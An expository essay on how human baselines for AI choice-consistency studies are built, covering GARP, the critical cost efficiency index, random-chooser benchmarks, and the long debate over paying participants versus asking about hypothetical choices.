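# Paid and hypothetical choices, and the choice of people, in human baselines for AI consistency

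## What a human baseline of choice consistency is

Researchers who test an AI system often report its score beside a human baseline, which is the result people got on the same task or a similar one. In research on choice consistency, the task is a series of decisions, typically how to divide a budget between two goods as their prices change, and the score measures how well the decisions agree with one another. Economists have scored people this way for decades, and researchers have more recently scored language models. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, chose more consistently than 347 people.

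The phrase "more consistent than people" has no meaning until someone names the people, what they stood to gain or lose, and the task. On the most common scale, which runs from 0 to 1, human scores in the earlier studies that Chen and colleagues collected range from 0.81 to 0.99. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) found an average of 0.51 among Danish households doing their everyday shopping. An AI system that scored 0.90 would be far above the Danish average, but above only some of the scores in the earlier studies and below others.

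### Consistency and accuracy

Accuracy is agreement with a correct answer, while consistency is agreement among a person's own decisions. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, so a person who writes 398 is wrong, and we can tell from that answer alone. Now suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. None of these choices is a mistake on its own, since there is no right drink, but no ranking of the drinks produces all three. A person can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by writing 398 every time they are asked for the product.

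The usual reason to care about inconsistent tastes in drinks like these is the money pump. Someone with these tastes who has juice would pay a little to swap it for coffee, a little more to swap the coffee for tea, and a little more again to get the juice back. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, give this as a reason to treat consistency as a crucial test of decision quality.

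The test is limited, though, because it assumes nothing about what is reasonable to want, as Choi and colleagues point out. In their experiment, participants divided points between a blue and a red account, and the computer then picked one account at even odds to determine the payoff. A participant who put every point in blue in every round would get a perfect consistency score, even in rounds where red offered a bigger prize for the same chance. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) makes the same point about AI systems, whose choices could satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still serve terrible goals. Consistency appeals to him because testing it needs no answer key. A researcher can easily generate many budget problems and check a model's responses against each other.

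### GARP and the CCEI

The standard test infers that a person who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another likes the first at least as much as the second. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is also taken to be at least as good as z. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a person's choices reveal x to be at least as good as y, directly or through such a chain, then x must have cost at least as much as y at the prices at which the person bought y. If x cost less, the person passed over a bundle that they supposedly like at least as well and that would have left them with money to spare.

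A person goes shopping twice, with 100 to spend each time. When the first good costs 1 and the second costs 2, they buy 20 units of the first and 40 of the second. When the first costs 2 and the second costs 1, they buy 40 of the first and 20 of the second.

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 40) | 100 (bought) | 80 |
| (40, 20) | 80 | 100 (bought) |

On the first trip the person spent 100 on (20, 40) when (40, 20) would have cost 80. On the second trip they spent 100 on (40, 20) when (20, 40) would have cost 80. Each choice reveals a strict preference for the bundle they bought over the other one, so the pair violates GARP. The pattern is also odd in everyday terms, because on both trips the person bought more of whichever good was more expensive.

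GARP matters because of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. A finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if the choices maximize some well-behaved utility function. (A utility function assigns each bundle a number, higher for bundles that the person likes better.) A person with stable tastes who chooses perfectly will therefore pass. The converse is stronger for testing. As Andrews stresses, once a set of choices passes, no further test of the same data can reject the idea that the chooser was maximizing some utility function.

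A pass-or-fail test, however, doesn't distinguish small violations from severe ones. Varian (1990) argued in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* that we shouldn't expect consumers to maximize utility exactly, and that for most purposes nearly maximizing is just as good. Experiments support this view. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) describe one in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* in which participants faced ten budgets over eight goods. Of these participants, 57% violated GARP, but very few of the violations were severe.

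Researchers therefore use the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, also due to Afriat. It shrinks every budget by the same factor, *e*, before any inference is drawn from a choice. With *e* at 0.90, a bundle bought for 100 counts as preferred to another only if the other cost no more than 90. Varian describes this as allowing the consumer a margin of error. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which no violations remain.

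In the example, the contradiction remains when *e* is 0.90, because each rejected bundle cost 80, which is less than the shrunken budget of 90. When *e* is 0.80, the shrunken budget equals the cost of the rejected bundle. The two choices then show only that each bundle is at least as good as the other, as they would for a person who liked both equally, and GARP permits this. Any *e* above 0.80 brings the contradiction back, so the CCEI is 0.80.

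A CCEI of 1 normally means no violations, but Andrews notes one exception. Suppose the person had bought 33⅓ units of each good on the second trip. This even bundle would also have cost exactly 100 on the first trip, so the first choice reveals that (20, 40) is at least as good. But (20, 40) would have cost only 80 on the second trip, and the person spent 100 on the even bundle instead, which violates GARP. Shrinking the budgets even slightly puts the even bundle out of reach on the first trip and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is still 1. Such exact ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the chooser spends the whole budget.

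A CCEI of 0.80 means that some utility function exists for which the person could never have done better than they did while spending more than 20% less, as Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. A more serious mistake is to read it as "this person wasted 20% of their money". Many papers do so, and Crawford and Pless describe their Danish households as wasting almost half their budget. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies something the person could have had for less, and it's unclear what that would be when no utility function fits the choices. The reading fails even if waste is measured by what the same bundles could have cost. In his example of two purchases, one bundle would have cost 80% of the budget at the other's prices, and the other bundle only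 50%. The CCEI is 0.80, as in the symmetrical example above, because a contradiction needs both of its links and shrinking the budgets to 80% breaks one of them. But swapping the two purchases would have saved 35% here, compared with 20% in the symmetrical example.

Echenique also doubts that the index ranks people properly, which matters more for comparisons with AI. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have the same two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Most people would call Alice the steadier chooser, but both get a CCEI of 0.80 because the score depends on the worst contradiction, not on how often it occurs. For this reason, careful studies report other indices alongside the CCEI. The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest set of a person's choices that contains no violation, and it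 would distinguish Alice from Bob. The money pump index measures how much money a trader could extract by exploiting the contradictions.

### The score of a random chooser

A consistency score means little without a second reference point, because anyone can pass with an easy set of budgets. Suppose one budget is larger than the other whatever the mix of goods, so that the two budget lines never cross. Nothing on the larger line is affordable under the smaller budget, so no pair of choices can conflict, and someone picking bundles at random would score 1. Andreoni and colleagues use this as their example of a test with no power.

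Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed the remedy that most studies still use. The researcher simulates consumers who choose at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely, and counts how many violate GARP. In the two shopping trips above, the budget lines cross at (33⅓, 33⅓). A random chooser violates GARP only if each choice falls on the third of its line that lies below the other budget line. The chance of that is one third times one third, or one in nine, so even a test this small would give eight out of nine random choosers a perfect score.

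More budgets make the test harder to pass. *Who Is (More) Rational?*, by Choi, Kariv and colleagues, tested 1,182 Dutch adults on 25 budgets each, drawn at random for each participant. Its online appendix reports that every simulated random chooser violated GARP on such budgets, with an average CCEI of 0.659. The real participants averaged 0.881, and more than half of them scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated choosers.

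Andreoni and colleagues analysed two other experiments. In one, participants divided money between themselves and a partner, and random choices on those budgets would have averaged a CCEI of 0.88, almost the same as that 0.881. In the other, about gambles, random choices would have averaged 0.82. The real participants averaged 0.998 and 0.98, respectively. So practically the same score can be a respectable human result on one set of budgets and the result of chance on another. How easily random choices pass can vary just as widely between tests within a single study. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which examines whether people treat several decisions as one problem or as separate ones, random choices would have a 43% chance of passing the most lenient test and about a one in ten million chance of passing the strictest.

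A weakness of Bronars's method is that real people don't choose at random. If the budget lines cross far from the bundles that people actually pick, the test may miss real inconsistency even when the simulated choosers often fail it. Andreoni and colleagues therefore prefer artificial participants assembled from real choices, taking one person's choice on the first budget, another's on the second, and so on. In an example with two budgets, Bronars's method gives about a 12% chance of a violation whatever the participants chose, while the alternative gives 25% for one pattern of real choices and zero for another. Choi and colleagues instead simulate people who have a goal but make errors. These simulated people choose each bundle with a probability proportional to *e*^(γ*U*), where *e* is here the mathematical constant, *U* is the bundle's utility and γ is the person's precision. When γ is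 zero, the choices are random. As it rises, errors that lose a lot of utility become rare. A researcher can then ask how noisy a maximizer would have to be to produce the scores that real people got.

The number of choices also affects the score, since an extra decision can add a contradiction but never remove one. This is the main explanation that Crawford and Pless offer for their figure of 0.51. Two earlier studies of shoppers found averages of 0.97 and 0.99, but they grouped purchases by month, leaving about 25 observations per household. Crawford and Pless used daily purchases, with an average of 129 shopping days a year. They also had to fill in about 98% of the prices, because a household's records show no price for a product on days when it didn't buy it. They drew these from the prices observed for that product on other occasions, and some of the inconsistency may come from those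 draws. They reply that their scores correlate with people's reported stress and worry, which an artefact of the data would not. This is a fair defence of the differences between households, but much weaker evidence that the average is right.

### Repeats, reversals and price lists

Budget experiments ask each person to make a couple of dozen decisions, and many studies use a shorter test. The simplest is to ask the same question twice, minutes or weeks apart, and count how often the answers differ. Researchers call a difference noise when it does not reflect a change in what the person wants. Two answers alone rarely show whether a difference is noise or a real change, and someone who likes both options equally can switch without contradicting themselves.

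Preference reversals come from asking about the same options in two ways. For example, an experimenter offers a person a choice between two bets, a 90% chance of 10 euros and a 10% chance of 85 euros. The person picks the first bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they name a higher price for the second.

Each row of a price list offers a choice between the same lottery and a sure amount of money, which rises from row to row. Anyone who prefers more money to less should switch at most once, from the lottery to the sure amount. A person who takes the sure amount at 4 euros, the lottery at 5, and the sure amount again at 6 has chosen inconsistently.

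A person can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone who answers every repeated question identically may still choose one option over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Choi and colleagues attribute low scores to several causes, including mistakes in calculating or clicking, rules of thumb that people use when a problem is hard, and preferences that shift with the reference point. They add in a footnote that rules of thumb can also raise scores, because a person overwhelmed by a task may adopt a crude rule and follow it faithfully, which makes their choices highly consistent but hides what they wanted.

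### Payment and participants

Paying participants is different from paying for their choices. Someone who gets a flat fee of 5 euros for finishing a questionnaire about lotteries gets the same amount whatever they answer, so their choices are hypothetical. A choice is incentivized if the person may really receive what they chose.

"May" is important there, because experimenters seldom pay for every choice. Under random payment, they draw one decision, or a few of the participants, and pay only for those. Choi and colleagues told their Dutch participants that each round offered up to 100 points, with 4 points worth a euro. After the 25th round, the computer drew a number from 1 to 25, and the participant received the earnings from that round only. Participants did not learn the result of any round along the way. This method is cheap, and it keeps the decisions separate. If all 25 rounds paid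 out, a participant could offset a gamble in one with caution in the next, and experimenters could not tell from any single round what the participant wanted. But under random payment, a round worth as much as 25 euros had only a 1 in 25 chance of counting.

The population from which an experiment recruits its participants is called a subject pool. University students are the familiar example, but studies of choice consistency have also used other pools. In one study that Andreoni and colleagues review, residents of a psychiatric hospital earned tokens to spend in the hospital's shop, and almost all of them chose consistently. Another offered bags of chips and boxes of juice to schoolchildren and college students. The second graders were relatively inconsistent, while the sixth graders were about as consistent as the college students. A study of drunk people found that their choices were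 surprisingly consistent.

Once the task is fixed, a researcher who sets up a human baseline still has to decide who takes part and what is at stake for them. A researcher who recruits whichever students are available and pays them a flat fee has made both decisions, perhaps without thinking about it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI systems in chemistry and biology, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and under what conditions they worked. Developers should also report any important differences between the tests given to the people and to the AI system.

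## The case for measuring people with real money at stake

Experimental economists would object to the flat fee. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, trace the objection to economists' presumption that participants don't work for free, and that they work harder and better when good performance earns them more. Psychologists, by contrast, believe that most people are interested enough in a task to work steadily without being paid for results. The economists' view owes much to Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for his laboratory experiments.

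### Smith's conditions for a controlled experiment

Smith mostly studied markets. A theory of trade predicts prices from what goods are worth to buyers and sellers, but an experimenter can't observe those values directly. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, proposed a solution he called induced value. The experimenter uses worthless tokens and promises to redeem each one for a set sum, such as $5. A buyer who pays $3.50 for a token keeps the $1.50 difference. As long as the buyer wants more money, the experimenter knows what the token is worth to them. Without the promise, Smith (1980) remarks in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, a participant has no more reason to buy a token than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares that carried no claim on the company.

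Smith gave the fullest version of the theory in 1982, in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*. It has five conditions, three of which (saliency, dominance and privacy) he credited to the economist Louis Wilde. Nonsatiation means participants always want more of the reward. Saliency means the reward depends on what they do, in a way they understand. Dominance means the reward outweighs anything else they care about during the experiment, such as boredom or the effort of working out an answer. Privacy means participants know only their own payoffs, which keeps envy and generosity out of the results. Parallelism is the claim that what holds in the laboratory also holds outside it under similar conditions.

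Cox and Sadiraj (2018) point out in *Incentives* that a flat fee does not satisfy saliency. Dominance is harder to judge because experimenters can't observe how tiresome a participant finds the task. Smith paid traders an extra 5 cents per trade in some of his market experiments, so that even a trade with almost no profit was worth the effort.

In experiments on consistency, unlike in Smith's markets, the researcher wants to find out what participants value rather than dictate it. But payment still serves part of the same purpose. By making 4 points worth a euro, Choi and colleagues gave value to points that would otherwise have had none, while leaving their Dutch participants free to decide how much risk to take with them.

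Economists also have a more basic reason to insist on payment. *The Method of Experimental Economics* (2005) argues that economic theories predict how people act when real rewards depend on their actions, so an experiment without such rewards doesn't test the theories. This also applies to GARP, because someone who will receive neither bundle isn't making a purchase.

### Effort, truth and appearances

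Payment serves three purposes, each with its own argument. The most familiar is to increase effort. Comparing lotteries is tedious, and participants on a flat fee are paid the same whether or not they do it carefully. Camerer and Hogarth describe a 1969 experiment by Kahneman and Peavler that found a physical sign of extra effort. Participants learned pairs of digits and nouns, then tried to recall the noun that went with each digit. Their pupils widened slightly more when a correct answer was worth 5 cents than when it was worth 1 cent. They recalled 55% of the nouns at the higher rate and 18% at the lower one.

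Real money can also give people a reason to answer truthfully. Suppose an experimenter asks for the lowest price at which someone would sell a lottery ticket. A person used to haggling may say 6 euros when they would accept 4. A common remedy is to draw an offer at random and buy the ticket at that offer if it is at least the price the person named. The person then does best to name 4. If they name 6 and the offer is 5, they miss out on 5 euros in cash and keep a ticket worth 4 euros to them. If they name 3, they may have to sell for 3.50.

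Economists call a payment rule incentive compatible if nobody can gain under it by choosing something they don't prefer. Cox and Sadiraj complain that many experiments with several decisions, particularly those on risk, use rules that aren't incentive compatible. Raising the stakes doesn't fix this, because it also gives people more reason to answer untruthfully.

Payment can also displace other motives, such as the wish to look generous or bold. Participants can make that impression at no cost when the gifts and gambles are hypothetical. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied pay and found that people say they would be more generous and take more risks than they do when the money is real. Holt and Laury cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which participants became less risk-seeking as the prizes grew.

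Some of these jobs matter more for consistency than others. Extra effort should reduce slips of every kind and so raise scores on most measures. Truthful answers matter mainly when a study asks about the same options in two ways, because someone who inflates their selling prices but chooses honestly will produce preference reversals. Removing the wish to look bold changes what people choose but may not make them more consistent, since a person can pretend to love risk in all 25 rounds and get a perfect score. Effort is therefore the main reason to pay the people in a consistency baseline.

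### The effort model

Smith and Walker (1993), in *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*, turned the argument about effort into a model. In simplified form, a participant chooses an amount of effort, *z*, to maximize

*s* × π(*z*) − *c*(*z*)

Here π(*z*) is the participant's expected payoff at normal stakes from effort *z*, *s* is the factor by which the experimenter multiplies the stakes, and *c*(*z*) is the burden of that effort in time, strain and boredom. The participant keeps thinking until the extra payoff from more thought would no longer make up for the extra burden. Smith's 2000 reprint of the paper defines error as the difference between what a person decides and what they would decide if deciding were no burden. Raising *s* makes errors more expensive but leaves the burden of thinking unchanged, so effort should rise and errors should shrink.

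This departs from textbook theory, which Smith (1991) criticizes in *Rational Choice* for ignoring the effort of deciding. In that theory, people take the best option whether it is better by a cent or by a thousand dollars. Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) conclude in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* that anyone who thinks the size of a loss affects behaviour must accept that participants care about something besides money.

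Smith and Walker surveyed 31 experimental studies to see whether the prediction holds. In several, higher rewards moved the typical decision towards the decision that theories of rational choice predict, and in virtually all, rewards reduced the scatter around it. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, analysed a large set of experimental choices and found that the noise in them varies with the costs and benefits of effort as their model predicts.

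The survey supports the effort model, but it is weaker evidence about consistency. Scatter around a prediction combines differences between people with each person's own inconsistency. If payment led everyone to adopt a similar strategy, the scatter would shrink even if each person remained just as inconsistent. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask the same person more than once.

### Harrison's flat payoffs

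The effort model implies that the total sum on offer matters less than the amount a participant loses by choosing badly. Glenn Harrison based a critique of his fellow experimenters on this point. Suppose a participant picks a number *x* between 0 and 100 and receives 10 − 0.001(*x* − 50)² dollars. The best choice is 50, which pays $10. Missing it by 10 in either direction costs 0.001 × 100 dollars, or 10 cents. Even the worst choices, 0 and 100, pay $7.50. Participants therefore have little reason to find the right answer, although the experiment pays well. If the experimenter multiplies the payoffs by ten, a miss of 10 costs a dollar.

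To apply the effort model to this payoff with made-up numbers, suppose that *z* minutes of thought leave an average squared error of 400/*z*, and that the participant values each minute at 10 cents. At normal stakes they do best to think for 2 minutes, which leaves a typical error of about 14. At four times the stakes they think for 4 minutes and the typical error falls to 10. At sixteen times the stakes they think for 8 minutes and it falls to about 7, so the experimenter has to pay sixteen times as much to halve the error. The exact rate depends on the made-up numbers, but greater precision becomes expensive whenever thinking has diminishing returns.

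Harrison's own target was research on first-price auctions, in which each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Take four bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10. If they all care only about their average earnings, in theory each should bid three quarters of their value. Real participants tend to bid more. Harrison (1989), in an earlier article also called *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that researchers had measured how far the bids lay from the prediction, when it was more natural to measure how much money the participants lost. In the example, someone with a value of $8 should bid $6, which earns $1.02 on average if the others follow the theory. A bid of $6.50 earns about 5 cents less. Harrison concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to reject the simple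 models.

Cox and colleagues, whose experiments he was criticizing, replied that he had worked from median bids. A median bid seldom wins, so changing it has little effect on expected earnings, and his method hid the larger losses of the people who did win. In one series of their auctions, profits averaged $22.48 per experiment, but bidding according to the theory would have earned $48.42. They also argued for testing whether small losses explain overbidding by making the losses bigger. Smith and Walker (1993) did so in *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, multiplying the normal payoffs by 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20, so that a participant could earn up to $250. Average overbidding did not fall, and if anything rose slightly, but the bids became significantly less scattered.

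Holt and Laury read this result as giving little support to the idea that noise explains overbidding. That is a fair reading, but the result doesn't show whether pay affects consistency. Participants can keep the same strategy at every level of pay and still carry it out more precisely when more is at stake, so their consistency can change even if the average doesn't.

Harrison later extended his critique to experiments on expected utility theory, which holds that people weigh the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. In *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists* (1994), he called the experimental evidence against the theory "either uninformative or unconvincing" and reported that better-designed experiments tend to support it. In *An Experimental Note on the Allais Paradox and Monetary Incentives*, Burke, Carter and colleagues tested how payment affects the Allais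 paradox, in which people's choice between two lotteries is inconsistent with their choice between two related ones. They found significantly fewer violations of the theory when the lotteries were real. Payment doesn't remove every anomaly, however. David Grether and Charles Plott still found preference reversals when they paid their participants in 1979.

The budget experiments that produce CCEI scores have flat payoffs too. Near a participant's favourite bundle, moving a few points from one account to the other hardly matters to them. Random payment flattens the payoffs further. If only one round in 25 counts, a 10-cent mistake costs 0.4 cents on average.

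### From stakes to repeated answers

To get from errors to consistency, we need a rule for how often a person makes them. Dickhaut, Rustichini and Smith (2009), in *A neuroeconomic theory of the decision process*, treat a choice between two options as a matter of probability, with an error rate that depends on the person's effort. The logit rule is a simpler version that leaves effort out and links errors directly to stakes. If option A is better than option B by an amount *d*, and the stakes are *s*, the probability of choosing A is

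*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*sd*))

This is the rule that Choi and colleagues used for their simulated people, applied to two options, with the stakes in place of the person's precision. If a person is asked the same question twice and doesn't remember their first answer, the probability that both answers are A or both are B is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

| Stakes × value difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Chance of the same answer twice |
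|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

Doubling the stakes from 1 to 2 raises the chance of a repeated answer from about 61% to 79%, although the person's tastes haven't changed. An AI system that repeated its answer 70% of the time would therefore look more consistent than these people at the lower stakes and less consistent than them at the higher stakes. This is the economists' basic case against unpaid human baselines. If the people had little reason to concentrate, some of the AI system's advantage may come from how the researcher ran the human side of the study.

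Taken literally, though, the rule is implausible, because it implies that people with no money at stake answer at random. Smith acknowledged in 1980 that imaginary profits can have what he called game value, because people like to do well. If this value rises with the imaginary profit, it pushes people in the same direction as money would. He worried that relying on it would make results depend more on the particular experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task.

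In the model, the effect of payment depends on game value, the participant's interest in the task itself. Adding a payment worth 1 on the scale in the table raises the chance of a repeated answer from 50% to 61% for someone with no interest in the task, but from 96% to 99% for someone whose interest is worth 4. So we can't work out from the logit rule alone how much an unpaid baseline understates people's consistency. That depends on how much they care about the task without pay, which has to be measured and probably varies across tasks and subject pools.

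### Is laboratory pay large enough?

If stakes matter so much, the usual laboratory payment may look too small. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues note in *Cognitive Biases* that experimental economists, who criticize psychologists for putting too little at stake, face the same criticism from other economists. They typically pay students a couple of hours' wages, and their critics argue that people would try harder when choosing a mortgage or a pension.

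Experimenters answer in part that pay only has to be large relative to the effort a task requires. Smith advised making rewards large relative to the complexity of the decision, and dividing 100 points between two accounts takes much less effort than choosing a mortgage. Experimenters can also point to studies that raised the stakes. Camerer and Hogarth found in their review that a disproportionate number of the effects on average behaviour came from introducing modest performance pay where there had been none. Raising a modest amount further was more likely to have no effect, and they saw little reason to expect substantial effects from very large incentives. Enke and colleagues later found much the same in Nairobi, where bonuses worth more than a month's income barely improved students' answers to reasoning problems.

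Smith also asked critics who call experiments unrealistic whether they had any data from outside the laboratory that pointed to a difference. If they had none, he regarded the criticism as speculation.

This defence is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Harrison's critique. Experimenters can't treat ordinary pay as sufficient when people behave as the theory predicts and as too flat when they don't. Smith (2002) recognized this problem in *Method in Experiment*, noting that every test of a theory also relies on auxiliary assumptions, including the assumption that the payoffs were adequate, and that people tend to raise these only when they discuss the finished research. A researcher measuring a human baseline can address this in advance by working out what a typical mistake costs a participant and then testing people from the same pool at several levels of pay. If their consistency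 stops rising as pay increases, more money would probably not have changed the baseline much.

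## The case for accepting hypothetical choices

Many psychologists would ask people to imagine the choice, with no real money at stake. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did this in *Prospect Theory* (1979), which set out the best-known rival to expected utility theory. They assumed that people often know how they would behave in a real choice and have no special reason to disguise what they want. Holt and Laury quote this defence in a commentary on *Experimental practices in economics* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2001), an article comparing how economists and psychologists run experiments.

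If both assumptions hold, paying people should make little difference, because they already know what they would choose and have no reason to misreport it. The assumptions are plausible for a simple question, such as whether you would rather have 3,000 euros for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. They are less plausible when someone has to name their lowest selling price for a lottery ticket or divide 25 budgets in a row. The defence also leaves out carelessness. A person may know which bundle they prefer and still click on the wrong one because the choice has no consequences.

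Hypothetical questions can also cover choices that no laboratory could offer for real. Kahneman and Tversky preferred large imaginary sums to what they called "contrived gambles for small stakes". Holt and Laury often hear a similar argument from psychologists at conferences, who say they would gladly pay participants if only pennies were involved, but they want to study major decisions. Losses are also hard to make real, because university ethics committees strongly object to experiments that take money from participants, as Camerer and Hogarth note.

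The psychologist Anton Kühberger made a more ambitious argument in his commentary on Hertwig and Ortmann. He argued that even a real decision is hypothetical at its core, because anyone making it has to imagine outcomes and feelings that don't exist yet. On this view, it is reasonable to ask people to imagine a choice, though not to imagine a perception. Kühberger admitted that the importance of a decision may change how people make it, and that nobody has a theory of when this happens. Without such a theory, researchers can't tell which hypothetical answers to trust.

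Camerer and Hogarth suggest that one reason people may work hard without performance pay is that those who like mental effort are especially likely to volunteer for experiments. They caution against assuming the same of students who take part for course credit or people surveyed in shopping malls. Whether an unpaid baseline is adequate may therefore depend on how the researcher recruited the participants.

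### What 74 experiments found

Camerer and Hogarth's review is the main evidence for the psychologists' side. They gathered the studies they knew of and added every article in four leading economics journals from 1990 to 1998 that varied financial incentives. They included only studies that varied pay substantially and reported enough detail to classify the effect. They did not claim that their sample was representative, and said that readers could treat the review as an "informed essay or collection of conjectures".

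They sorted the results by whether higher pay improved average performance, worsened it or left it unchanged. A separate category covered tasks in which pay changed behaviour but no choice counts as better than another, such as deciding how much money to give a stranger. They set aside a few studies that changed something else along with the pay.

Pay most often had no effect on average performance, but this varied by task. In judgment and decision tasks, such as recalling a list or predicting an outcome, pay helped in 15 cases, hurt in eight and made no difference in five. In games and markets, it helped in seven and made no difference in 15. Camerer and Hogarth also say that pay has little effect on average choices between gambles, but their count is less clear. Eight results showed more caution with higher pay, two showed less, and only three showed no change. They also acknowledge that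 some studies may have been too small to detect an effect.

Pay tended to help when more effort led directly to better results. In one study, participants memorized a list of checks that accountants use when auditing a firm. Those who earned money for each correct answer worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When participants only had to recognize the items on a new list, paying per correct answer hardly helped (16.3 compared with 15.8).

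Extra effort can also make performance worse. Another study asked people to predict which students had won honours, and gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Participants paid a flat fee generally used the formula, while those paid for correct predictions tended to abandon it for their own judgment and did worse. In a third experiment, prizes for speed cut the average time on an easy puzzle from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes, but raised it from 7.4 to 11.1 minutes on a harder version that required an unusual idea.

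### Knowledge, effort and the task

Camerer and Hogarth explain these differences by extending Smith and Walker's effort model. They borrow three terms from the economics of production. Labour is mental effort, which depends on pay and on how much a person enjoys the task. Capital is what the person already knows how to do, including rules of thumb, formulas and experience. Production is what the task requires. Pay can increase labour within minutes, but capital usually takes much longer to build.

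Their example is a puzzle about finding the cheapest route through a network of stops. Someone can solve it with labour alone, by adding up the cost of every route. Someone who knows the trick of working backwards from the destination gets the same answer with much less effort. Pay won't help a person who doesn't know the trick if the network is too big to check by hand, and it isn't needed if there are only two routes, because everyone will succeed without it. Pay matters most between these extremes, when a person has the knowledge to do better but isn't yet using it.

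The effect of payment can vary a lot between people. In one of the reviewed studies, paying for correct answers to judgment problems reduced the overall error rate only from 46% to 41%, but among participants who scored high on a psychological test of perceptual skill, the rate fell from 44% to 21%.

The framework suggests that payment could even lower consistency scores in budget experiments. Choi and colleagues noted that people who follow a crude rule can score highly. A participant on a flat fee might spend half of every budget on each good, which never violates GARP. With real money at stake, the same person might weigh up each round separately, as the people who abandoned the formula did, and make inconsistent choices. The review doesn't establish how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that unpaid baselines always understate people's consistency.

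### Why an unchanged average is not enough

People who cite the review against paying participants usually rely on its finding about averages. But consistency can change while the average stays the same, as with the bids in Smith and Walker's auctions. Suppose half of a group prefers tea and half prefers coffee, and each person picks their favourite 73% of the time when the choice is hypothetical and 98% of the time when they will really get the drink. Half of the group picks tea in both cases, so a study of average behaviour would find no effect, even though the chance that a person gives the same answer twice rises from 61% to 96%.

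Camerer and Hogarth, like Smith and Walker, found that higher pay often reduced the variance of responses. In one experiment they describe, participants bid for a ticket worth $3 under a rule that made $3 the best bid. Raising the cost of a $1 mistake from 1 cent to 20 cents had no significant effect on the average bid but halved the standard deviation. Since the ticket was worth the same to everyone, the differences between bids must have come mostly from errors rather than tastes. Reducing those errors will also make each person more consistent if the errors vary from one occasion to the next, but a participant who misunderstands the rule may repeat the same wrong bid every time.

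The review therefore supports hypothetical choices less fully than people often suggest. It is good evidence that pay often doesn't change average behaviour, but its finding on variance favours the economists. Its finding that introducing pay mattered more often than raising it also favours them, because paid and unpaid baselines differ in whether people are paid at all. Only a few of the 74 studies directly counted contradictions in people's choices, and their results were mixed.

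Camerer and Hogarth suggest that pay often reduces variance by preventing extreme answers, which probably come from participants who aren't thinking. Statistical methods that give outliers less weight could handle these answers more cheaply. That works for estimating an average price, but it would be a mistake in a consistency baseline, because giving the most erratic people less weight automatically raises the human score. Practice is a better substitute for pay. In first-price auctions, one session of experience reduced the scatter of bids about as much as a twentyfold increase in pay. Camerer and Hogarth propose that experimenters who don't pay for performance should at least report results from experienced participants.

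The review's best-known claim, as Camerer and Hogarth put it in their abstract, is that no replicated study has made violations of rationality disappear purely by raising incentives. The body of the paper makes the narrower claim that no replicated study has rejected a theory of rational choice at low stakes, in favour of a well-specified psychological alternative, and then accepted the theory at high stakes. The claim is a good answer to economists who expect every anomaly to vanish once the stakes are high enough. But it doesn't show that paid and unpaid people are equally consistent, because payment could halve the number of violations without contradicting either version.

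### Two disciplines and their customs

Researchers' decisions about whether to pay participants have depended more on their discipline than on this evidence. Camerer and Hogarth searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997, and every experiment they found paid participants based on performance. Hertwig and Ortmann examined ten years of the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, a major outlet for psychologists who study choice. Of the 186 relevant studies, 48 (26%) used financial incentives. The share fell to 15% when they left out studies by economists and by four psychologists who often paid participants.

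Of those 48 studies, only ten tested whether payment made a difference. Hertwig and Ortmann concluded from these that pay often brings decisions closer to what theories of rational choice prescribe and can substantially reduce variability. The psychologist Denis Hilton read the evidence less favourably. He combined their results with Camerer and Hogarth's and found that, of 43 cases, incentives made people more rational in 23, had no effect in seven and did harm in 13.

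Part of the disagreement is about what experiments are for. Economists mostly test theories about people who pursue rewards, so they treat variability as a nuisance. *Different perspectives of human behavior entail different experimental practices* (2001), another commentary on Hertwig and Ortmann, objects that psychologists don't always want to reduce variability, because differences between individuals are valuable data. A human baseline should also show whether some people are far less consistent than others. But if participants are paid a flat fee, some differences may reflect only how bored each person was.

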